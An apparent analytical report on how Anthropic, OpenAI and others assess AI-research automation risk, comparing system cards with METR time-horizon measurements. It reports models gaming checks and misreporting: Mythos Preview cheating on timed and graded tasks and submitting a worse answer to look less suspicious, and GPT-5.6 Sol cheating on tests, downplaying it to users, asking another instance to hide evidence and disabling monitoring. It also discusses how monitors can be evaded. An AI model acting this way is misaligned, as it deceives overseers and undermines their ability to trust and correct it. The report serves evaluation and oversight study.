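Anthropic made the unusual decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release and offer it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. METR's time-horizon estimate concerned a different question, however Anthropic interpreted it internally.

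### What Anthropic used to assess Mythos Preview

That question was whether the model could automate AI research. Under version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview met neither condition, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

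Its own research tasks contributed nothing to this conclusion, because recent models exceeded the best human results on nearly all of them. They are still of interest, because Anthropic had expressed some of the scores as hours of human effort. For three tasks it defined a level equivalent to 40 hours:

| Task | 40-hour level | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
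| Speed up graphics-processor code | 300 times faster | 252 | 190 | 399 | 449 |
| Forecast a time series | Error below 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.68 |
| Write a compiler | 90% of complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 81% |

Reaching a 40-hour level on one task is much less than having a 40-hour horizon, which requires success on half of a varied set of 40-hour tasks. The scores also depend on the scaffold. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster in the standard scaffold, just short of the 200 times required for the 8-hour level, and 427 times faster in an experimental scaffold, well past the 40-hour level.

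Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one task, it moved the computation out of the part of the program that was being timed. In another, it found the answers that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded these attempts. The *Alignment Risk Update* mentions one transcript in which the model had several unfairly good solutions to choose from and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. The model lowered its own score on an AI research test, which is the behavior METR worries about when it looks for sandbagging.

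Anthropic repeated its staff survey with 18 people, still a small sample and only two more than before. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, but it did not do so this time. METR had sent Anthropic its list of objections 13 days before the card came out. Reporting the initial answers avoided one of the problems on that list, though Anthropic does not mention any connection.

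Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and on how research was going. Staff had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this, so it gives three examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had to make a program run faster. It then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded a random outlier as a new best result. A good researcher would not do that, but because Anthropic chose the examples, they can't show how often the model makes such mistakes.

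### An index in place of hours

Anthropic also introduced the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, in this card. It is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Anthropic built the AECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. In its standard form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

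score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so a model can get an index value without having taken every test.

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, but METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Anthropic infers it from how well AI models do. The index therefore has no natural unit. Anthropic fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a value of 130, and a ten-point difference doesn't correspond to any amount of human work. The advantage is that Anthropic can keep adding harder benchmarks. Even so, it had few difficult enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's value was quite uncertain.

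Anthropic uses the index mainly to see whether progress is speeding up. It fits one straight line to the index values of its best models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. Using three dates, it found that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast. Most of that range is above the twofold threshold in Anthropic's policy, but the threshold applies only if automation caused the acceleration, and Anthropic gives four reasons to think it did not.

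The most direct reason is that Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said they had made those advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic concedes that this is the part it can least support with public evidence, because the details of the research are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

Another reason is that the index lags behind what models can do, which makes it a poor early warning. The faster progress that led to Mythos Preview could only have come from the models that helped to build it, so that progress isn't evidence of what Mythos Preview itself can do. If a new model could double the pace of research, the index would show it only after the company had used that model to build its successors. METR's horizon doesn't have this delay, because it measures the new model directly.

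Anthropic also surveyed technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive (geometric mean) as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that the overall pace of progress less than doubled, because research also needs computing power and meets diminishing returns. It says that doubling the pace would require productivity to rise roughly ten times further, to about 40 times the level without AI. If progress follows a simple power law in productivity, a fourfold gain would then speed it up by only about 30%. Anthropic does not publish the underlying estimate, so outsiders cannot check how much the result depends on it. The fourfold figure is also a self-assessment of the kind that METR distrusts.

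The last reason is that when Anthropic investigated early reports of major discoveries by the model, the discoveries turned out to be smaller than reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it investigated only claims of success, which may have biased this finding.

### Outsiders' predictions of the missing horizon

Anthropic didn't convert its index into hours, but outsiders did. One method is in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a blog post by someone who works on Epoch AI's index. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* takes index values read off Anthropic's chart and fits a line between them and the logarithm of METR's horizons. Each additional point on the index then multiplies the predicted horizon by the same factor. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* converts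 the jump in the index since Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of the horizon. Starting from 12 hours, that gives 87. In the forum discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a commenter used the model's score on SWE-bench Verified instead. The predictions for Mythos Preview varied widely:

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Line through index values, first version | 40.3 h | 5.5 h |
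| Line through index values, recalculated for Opus 4.8 | 33.8 h | 4.6 h |
| Jump in the index since Opus 4.6 | 87 h | No prediction |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.4 h | 11 h |
| METR's measurement of an early version | At least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) | 3.1 h |

METR's measurement hardly tests the predictions at the 50% level. Three of the four fall inside its interval, which is wide enough to include both 10 and 50 hours. Only the 87-hour prediction falls outside, but METR's suite could not have measured a horizon that long precisely.

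The 80% horizon is a better test because it is in a range where METR has more tasks. METR's result was about a third lower than the recalculated prediction and 44% lower than the first one. The prediction from SWE-bench was more than three times too high. That method had already been wrong about Opus 4.6, giving it a horizon of 6 hours when METR had measured 12. The commenter recognized the likely problem, that scores on SWE-bench Verified level off at an unknown point below 100%.

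The comparison is not quite like for like, however, because Anthropic calculated the index value for the version it launched in April, and METR had tested an earlier one. The UK AI Security Institute found that the April version did substantially better on some of its cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also describes that version as much stronger. A similar gap in software engineering could explain why METR's result was lower than predicted. According to the regression's write-up, this is plausible, but only a METR result for the launch version could settle whether the relationship still holds. Because the predicted horizon is 34 to 40 hours, the existing suite could test only the 80% figure.

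The predictions also change when Anthropic changes its data. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic calculated the new model's value from 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier launches. The blog assumes that the other values on the new chart also came from the smaller set, and refits the line. This lowered the prediction for Mythos Preview by 16% and the one for Opus 4.7 from 18.8 hours to 15.4. The prediction for Opus 4.8 was 20 hours. METR has published no estimate for Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8 to check these predictions against.

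The conversions are rough evidence that Mythos Preview was a large step beyond Opus 4.6. They can't replace an independent measurement, because most of the benchmarks behind the index belong to Anthropic.

### Opus 5 without an outside figure

In July 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5 as it had for Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time. It again saw no lasting doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, and the model was again not close to replacing its researchers. The section on AI research in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 does not mention METR.

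Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within their intervals of roughly four points or more in each direction. But Anthropic had seen a clear difference in a test for the biology section of the card, in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Opus 5 had two attempts. In one it delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up part of the goal, and in the other it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. It kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are very few, but they suggest that models with nearly equal scores can differ greatly on long projects, which a time horizon is supposed to capture.

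Anthropic now also tracked acceleration with internal measures that combine productivity estimates with data on how staff use its models. These showed that AI was helping substantially with well-defined engineering work and less with research judgment. Anthropic publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons. The benchmarks are also mostly private, and the assessment relies partly on the officer's judgment about daily use, so an outsider could reproduce little of it.

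As of August 2026, METR's list included no Claude model later than Mythos Preview. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in, so it probably had no such estimate for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or Opus 5. A METR estimate would have been the obvious outside check on Anthropic's case, but less useful than it would have been a year earlier, because METR's task suite could no longer measure models this strong.

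A review of the reasoning, like the one METR had written about Opus 4.6, does not depend on the suite. Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August, again covering automated AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so, and recommended that it at least do so next time.

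## GPT-5.6 Sol: a card that reports the test but not the number

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, four weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI gave METR's test its own section in the system card, but that section doesn't include a time horizon. METR published a short report the same day with three time horizons, the longest about 24 times the shortest.

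Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models; the other two, Terra and Luna, are cheaper. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered the models only to a small group of trusted partners, then released them generally on 9 July. METR's findings were public 13 days before most customers could use Sol.

METR failed to get a clear result despite having good access. It had the final version of Sol, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safety restrictions), and the raw reasoning traces. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold, with which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored so low, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

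### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR started with its usual procedure on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, using ReAct, a simple scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. It detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in that scaffold. In general terms, Sol sometimes got hold of information about hidden tests or expected answers that it was not supposed to have. METR does not publish the cheating rate, but it shows how much the time horizon depends on the scoring of these attempts:

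| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 43% |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | 78% |
| As successes | More than 270 h | Not given | 91% or more |

The last column is only an illustration, because METR gives no slope for Sol's curve and the calculation uses GPT-5's slope of 0.58 instead. It shows that a 24-fold difference in the horizon can come from roughly a doubling of the success rate on the longest tasks.

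The gap is so large because the suite has few tasks of 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also notes. If a model fails about half of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% where METR has data. If it passes nine out of ten, the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite, and a slight change in slope can move the crossing point by weeks of human work.

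Counting cheats as successes had multiplied the estimate by only about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 2.3 for GPT-5.4. Even with the extra successes, those models failed enough long tasks to keep the crossing point within the suite's range. The scoring rule therefore has a larger effect as models approach the suite's limit, even if they don't cheat more often.

Leaving out the cheating attempts is a compromise that can still bias the estimate. It left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which means Sol cheated in every attempt at them. If Sol cheats mainly on tasks it can't do otherwise, leaving out those attempts removes the hardest tasks and inflates the estimate. If Sol could have solved some of them legitimately, counting the attempts as failures understates its ability. The runs can't show which is true, because Sol never finished those tasks without cheating.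 The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work, so the remaining data put practically no upper limit on the estimate.

METR's standard rule makes sense for measuring how often the model delivers acceptable work. It is less cautious as a measure of risk, because it produces the lowest of the three estimates and gives no credit for tasks the model cheated on but could have done honestly. Sol's interval under the standard rule reaches 40 hours, the level at which METR had said it would start to worry, and the other two estimates are well above that. METR does not make this comparison and considers none of the three estimates robust.

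Undetected cheating would push all three estimates up, because METR would have counted those attempts as successes. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubts that METR caught all the cheating. METR notes that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions might therefore have produced a usable estimate, but METR does not report trying any.

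Sol's rank among other models also depends on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3 hours roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. Counting cheats as successes would put Sol far ahead of both. Transformer compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for a barefoot person and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots. The technology news site eWEEK (2026) points out that the test does not establish that Sol can reliably do 270 hours of human work.

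### A judgment without a usable measurement

METR still assessed the risk, and it does not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This conclusion is closer to OpenAI's policy than those in METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which used METR's own danger level, a tenfold speed-up of researchers. But OpenAI was deciding whether the three models reached High, the lower threshold. It concluded that none did, and METR gives no opinion on that.

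Benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led METR to believe that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

The trend in time horizons is public, and METR measured much of it. METR estimated a horizon of 5 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.4, released in March, and a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. At that rate, an OpenAI model would have reached a little over 10 hours by the date of the Sol report, which is close to the 11.3 hours from the standard rule and far below 71 or 270. However, the trend can only predict what a typical new model will be like, and developers test a model before release to find out whether it is typical.

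The benchmark scores were evidence about Sol itself, but they came from OpenAI, and METR doesn't list them or say whether it checked any. Apart from its own runs, which it considered unreliable, METR depended on OpenAI for evidence that this particular model was not an exceptional jump. That is a weaker outside check than METR provided for GPT-5, when it also relied on OpenAI's assurances but had its own measurement.

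In the preview card, OpenAI also replaced two of its own older self-improvement tests. One was nearly saturated. The other, OPQA, the set of real research bottlenecks of which GPT-5 had solved 2%, contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. These were good reasons to replace the tests, but readers lost a way to compare Sol with earlier models at the same launch where METR's measurement failed.

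Even so, METR's conclusion is probably right. Outside testers at Irregular found Sol's hacking skills on par with GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. In Irregular's long attack scenarios, Sol succeeded 28% of the time on average, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Scores that OpenAI published in July are also hard to reconcile with a 270-hour horizon. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, Sol scored 64.6% and Mythos Preview 77.8%. On an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Sol was a point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. thezvi agrees that Sol is below Critical and adds that its cheating makes it less useful for AI research.

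METR's dependence on OpenAI's data did little harm here because full automation of AI research is a very high threshold and Sol was not close to it. The same method would be much less convincing for a model near the threshold, where a few favorable scores from the developer could decide the outcome.

### What OpenAI's summary left out and added

Section 9.1.3.6 of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) is a single paragraph that OpenAI labels as its own summary of METR's report. It describes the test, explains that the result depends heavily on how cheating is treated, and mentions an "unusually high" rate of detected cheating. It says that METR did not consider the result robust but judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The summary is accurate, and OpenAI links to the full report.

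None of the three estimates appears in the section. OpenAI could reasonably decline to print 11.3 hours by itself, since METR does not endorse that figure and people would have quoted it without the caveats. Printing all three would have avoided this problem. Without them, readers can't tell whether the scoring rule changed the estimate by 10% or by a factor of 24. The summary also omits METR's judgment about the Critical level and its discussion of what the cheating implies about OpenAI's monitoring.

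OpenAI also changed the grounds for METR's conclusion. According to its summary, METR considered "other evaluation results and incident-reporting shared by OpenAI". METR itself cites benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and discusses the incidents separately as evidence about how the model tends to behave. OpenAI therefore left out the long-term trend, the only ground that did not come from OpenAI. The omission makes METR's judgment look even less independent than it was, which doesn't flatter OpenAI, so careless summarizing is a more likely explanation than spin.

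The summary adds an explanation of the cheating that is not in METR's report. OpenAI believes the behavior may reflect improved instruction following and training intended to make the model more persistent. METR mentions only the model's tendencies, the prompts and the wording of the tasks. OpenAI does write "we believe", but a reader could easily miss that the summary switches from METR's findings to OpenAI's interpretation.

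Some evidence supports the persistence explanation. OpenAI simulated its own staff's use of Sol by having GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue the same beginnings of real coding sessions with simulated tools. A monitor rated the severity of any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI saw a similar increase in actual internal use. It found no case of level 4, which is misbehavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The problem could be worse when the model's instructions stressed persistence, which is the best evidence that persistence is a cause.

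Improved instruction following is a less plausible cause, because METR counts strategies that the task forbids as cheating. A model that followed instructions better should use those strategies less often, unless it treats finishing the task as more important than following the rules about how to do it. OpenAI also says in the card that Sol interprets instructions too permissively and assumes that anything not explicitly prohibited is allowed. That could explain why it would use a loophole the instructions didn't mention, but not why it would break a stated rule.

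OpenAI stresses that the absolute rates of misbehavior in its simulation were low. The highest rate at level 3 was about 0.25%, for getting around restrictions. thezvi and Transformer point out that this is one coding task in 400, which they don't find low. thezvi also considers it a lower bound, because users don't always find out what the model did. These figures can't be compared with METR's unpublished rate, since METR counted cheating on difficult tests and OpenAI counted only serious misbehavior in ordinary work.

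### Is visible cheating reassuring?

METR mainly tested what Sol can do, but much of its short report covers how the model tends to behave. METR's own runs and the incidents that OpenAI shared showed fairly open misconduct, including cheating and concealing misbehavior. METR calls this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", reasoning that because OpenAI noticed and reported these problems, it would probably also have noticed worse ones, such as the model systematically pursuing power or pretending to share its developer's goals.

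METR credits OpenAI for three practices. OpenAI does not train the model against its reasoning traces, which makes the model less likely to hide its intentions in them. OpenAI also monitors internal use extensively, and it told METR about the incidents it found.

METR warns that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. In some of the reported incidents, Sol had tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment. METR says a normal pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether a model is well behaved or just good at evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

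thezvi considers this a valid point but also spin. Sol cheats so blatantly that catching it is no great achievement. The more important finding, in this view, is that the model cheats even when someone is likely to notice, and already makes clumsy attempts to avoid detection. A model skilled enough to succeed would leave its developers helpless, and thezvi sees every reason to expect that training will push models toward that skill.

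METR emphasizes that visible cheating is good evidence that the monitors work to some extent, while thezvi emphasizes that it reflects badly on the model. They also disagree about how far success with obvious cases carries over to subtle ones, and there thezvi has the better argument. Catching many blatant cheats shows only that the monitors catch blatant cheats. Measuring what share of subtle cheats they catch requires testing them on known misbehavior. METR had done this on a small scale for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when its monitor caught 95% of known cheats by other models.

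Later evidence supports both of them. The July general-release version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes new tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Monitors that could read Sol's reasoning remained effective, but monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable. In one test, the institute asked Sol to aim for impossibly good scores. In its reasoning, Sol often described its strategy as cheating, then played it down or omitted it in its message to the user. In some cases it also took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to get past the checks it expected.

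So Sol's misconduct was visible mainly to people who could read its reasoning. That makes OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning traces the most important of the three practices, and METR's reassurance therefore applies to OpenAI and a few outside testers more than to customers. The reassurance would no longer hold if models learned to control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI tested this ability by asking models to follow arbitrary rules as they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of about 5,000 tokens, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Sol's rate is very low but about three times GPT-5.5's, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

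Transformer raises another doubt, based on work by Apollo Research for the preview card. Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have been less aware of the tests, or it may have been aware without mentioning it. The second possibility would weaken METR's argument, which depends on problems showing up where monitors can see them.

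Other results in the card make a general habit of concealment less likely. OpenAI found that on a set of alignment tests, Sol reasoned more often than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded or monitored. When Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, its accuracy did not drop. In another sandbagging test, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. thezvi is suspicious of this too, because a model that optimizes its answers for the wrong grader can score badly without appearing to underperform on purpose.

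### The July card and the August update

In June, OpenAI promised an updated card for the general release, but the July version repeats the METR paragraph word for word. By then, METR's estimates had been public for 13 days, and news sites had reported them. On 3 August, OpenAI added a passage about another subject but did not add METR's estimates.

However, the July card does give cheating rates from another outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute. In its tests of hacking skills, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. This is some evidence against the impression that Sol is unusually dishonest, and it fits METR's remark that cheating depends partly on the test setup. METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, so readers can't check whether that model would also have cheated more than Sol on METR's tasks.

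The July card does include a different kind of time horizon. The institute estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Sol can solve math problems that take people 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The institute considers a short horizon favorable here because monitors cannot read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Sol's result was below the trend estimated by Redwood Research, another research group. OpenAI published this figure but continued to omit METR's.

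On 6 August, OpenAI released an updated version of Sol for ChatGPT with its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which has no METR passage. OpenAI also did not repeat its self-improvement tests, because the new version had similar capabilities to the July one in several other evaluations. It carried over the conclusion that Sol was below High. This is reasonable for a small update, but the card also has no section on alignment, so it does not show whether the new version cheats less.

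### Long tasks in the launch posts

OpenAI did not mention METR or a time horizon in either launch post, so it also passed up the chance to advertise a 270-hour figure. It did promote Sol for long tasks. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the June post, uses the term "long-horizon" for genomics analyses and security work.

OpenAI's July post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports a record score of 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of "long-running professional workflows" in 55 fields, 13.1 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. It also claims the best result so far on DeepSWE, which it describes as a test of long-horizon engineering in real codebases. These scores show how Sol compares with other models on a fixed set of work, but customers can't use them to estimate how long a task they could give Sol or how often it would fail.

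In the post, the president of the code-editor company Cursor praises GPT-5.6 as an exciting step forward in persistence, but in the card, OpenAI names training for persistence as a likely cause of the cheating. OpenAI also advises users in the card to supervise Sol's coding work, particularly over long sessions. The post omits this advice and advertises that some tasks now need less guidance. Commenting on the advice, thezvi remarks that users are increasingly not supervising such work, and that not having to is the whole point.

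OpenAI used its self-improvement tests for both purposes. In the card, they support the conclusion that Sol is below High. In the post, OpenAI presents them as a measure of "progress towards recursive self-improvement" (AI that helps to build better AI), under a heading about how GPT-5.6 accelerates the company:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Limit mentioned in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research | 50% | 68.3% | Solves only some of the difficult ones |
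| Write faster code for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% | None |
| Shorten the training of a small language model | 2.65% | 9.69% | Small setup; the best human solution scores 72.38% |
| Improve an existing model within five hours | 38.8% | 50.3% | Often uses a narrow set of strategies |

On OpenAI's combined index of such tests, Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says in the post that Sol is speeding up internal research "across the board" and that each active researcher was using more than twice as many output tokens per day as at the peak with GPT-5.5. It admits that such usage figures alone do not measure research progress. Neither claim contradicts METR's conclusion, because a model can speed up research considerably without automating it. Customers could read in the post how much Sol helps with AI research, but they had to follow the link in the card to learn that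 METR could not measure how long a task Sol can do.

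## Launches without a METR figure: Google, xAI, Meta, Amazon and several OpenAI models

In its card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI at least reported METR's test. In the seven months before that launch, five OpenAI cards had no METR section: those for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used METR's tasks to assess Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave no time horizon in those assessments. METR measured most of these models after their release, and it also measured Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI:

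| Model | Launch | Added to METR's list | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | No entry | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 46 to 73 days |
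| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | No entry | |

The launch date of Gemini 3 Pro comes from Epoch AI. Google dates its Gemini 3.1 Pro card only by month, so the delay for that model is given as a range.

### What OpenAI used instead

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had listed five of its own tests of AI self-improvement, followed by METR's evaluation. The later cards have fewer tests:

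| Model | OpenAI's own self-improvement tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | SWE-Lancer, PaperBench, MLE-Bench, OpenAI PRs, OPQA |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex | PaperBench, MLE-Bench, OpenAI PRs, OPQA |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Monorepo-Bench, OPQA |
| GPT-5.4 | Monorepo-Bench, MLE-Bench, OPQA |
| GPT-5.5 | Monorepo-Bench, MLE-Bench, research debugging, OPQA |

PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce published AI research, and MLE-Bench tests how well it does in data science competitions. OpenAI PRs and Monorepo-Bench both test whether it can reproduce real changes to a company's code. OPQA consists of 20 research problems that each held up a major project at OpenAI.

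OpenAI concluded from these tests that its models remained below High. However, the paragraph stating this conclusion in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) twice names GPT-5.4 Thinking instead of GPT-5.5, evidently because OpenAI copied it from the earlier card. The results below it are for GPT-5.5, so the mistake probably doesn't affect the decision.

OPQA showed little about progress because it was too hard, while METR's measure could detect a change. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, still lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as having the best OPQA score, at 8%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports 8.33% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 4.16% for GPT-5.4. OPQA has 20 problems, each worth 5%, so these scores differ by less than one problem. On METR's enlarged suite, the time horizon rose from about 4 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to about 6 hours for its successors.

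OpenAI still used outside testers. Irregular tested the hacking skills of all five models, and Apollo Research tested at least four of them for deception and sabotage. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5. But the cards included no outside estimate of how much software or research work a model could do by itself.

One possible reason is that the forecast in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered OpenAI's models for the next six months, until 19 May 2026. All five launches fell within that period, and Sol, the next model with a METR section, came five weeks after it ended. METR may have meant the forecast to make a new evaluation at each launch unnecessary. But the forecast assumed that progress stayed on trend, so someone had to check each new model against it. OpenAI doesn't mention the forecast in its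 cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4, and METR published its checks on those three models only after their release.

### Long-range autonomy and GPT-5.3-Codex

A time-horizon estimate would have been most useful for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers or sabotage research inside the company that built it, if it could work independently for long enough. OpenAI calls this capacity "long-range autonomy". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI has no robust tests or thresholds for it and has "had to lean on proxy evaluations" such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line coding tasks.

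Under OpenAI's reading of its Preparedness Framework, the safeguards it had to provide also depended on this ability, which it could not measure well. In a note in the card, OpenAI says the framework's wording is ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity requires safeguards. OpenAI says it meant to require them only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

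TerminalBench is a poor substitute for a time horizon because it measures the percentage of tasks a model solves, not how long a task the model can handle. The result also depends on the scaffold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.7% on TerminalBench 2.0 with a standard scaffold and 77.3% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

Other results in the GPT-5.3-Codex card suggest that the model had gained autonomy. OpenAI concludes from its simulated network attacks that long-horizon autonomy had improved. CAISI saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis and 50 million or more tokens. Apollo scored its ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was largely of this kind.

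There was also evidence for OpenAI's view. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Apollo's sabotage tasks were short, and Apollo had explicitly told the model to carry out the sabotage. OpenAI had monitored internal use of its models for five months and had seen signs of a low tendency to misbehave. METR's estimate, published 15 days after the launch, would have strengthened the case, because an 80% horizon of only 47 minutes is more direct evidence of limited autonomy than a TerminalBench score.

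OpenAI reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, again based on TerminalBench and the limited coherence it had seen in internal use. The conclusion was harder to accept for GPT-5.5, which kept up vulnerability research for several days in one of OpenAI's own tests, though the campaigns were supervised and redirected along the way. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it. One task can't establish a time horizon, but this was the closest thing in the card to an outside measurement of one. METR has published no estimate for the model.

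OpenAI also included a rough time-horizon analysis of its own. Its research debugging test consists of 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI estimated how long each fix had originally taken and compared GPT-5.5's success on shorter and longer problems. The model's success rate fell as the problems got longer, which is also the pattern in METR's curve.

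These results can't be read as METR hours, however. OpenAI's test is easier in one respect, because it counted any help that would unblock the researcher as a success, even a partial explanation of the bug, whereas METR's tasks have to be completed. It is harder in another, because OpenAI's times are for people who knew the code, and they usually get more done in an hour than the contractors new to the code who supplied most of METR's times. The two differences might roughly cancel out, but nobody has tested both measures on the same tasks.

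### Google: METR's tasks without METR's measure

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the automation threshold if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration threshold if Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Each has a lower "alert threshold", which warns that a model may soon reach the full threshold.

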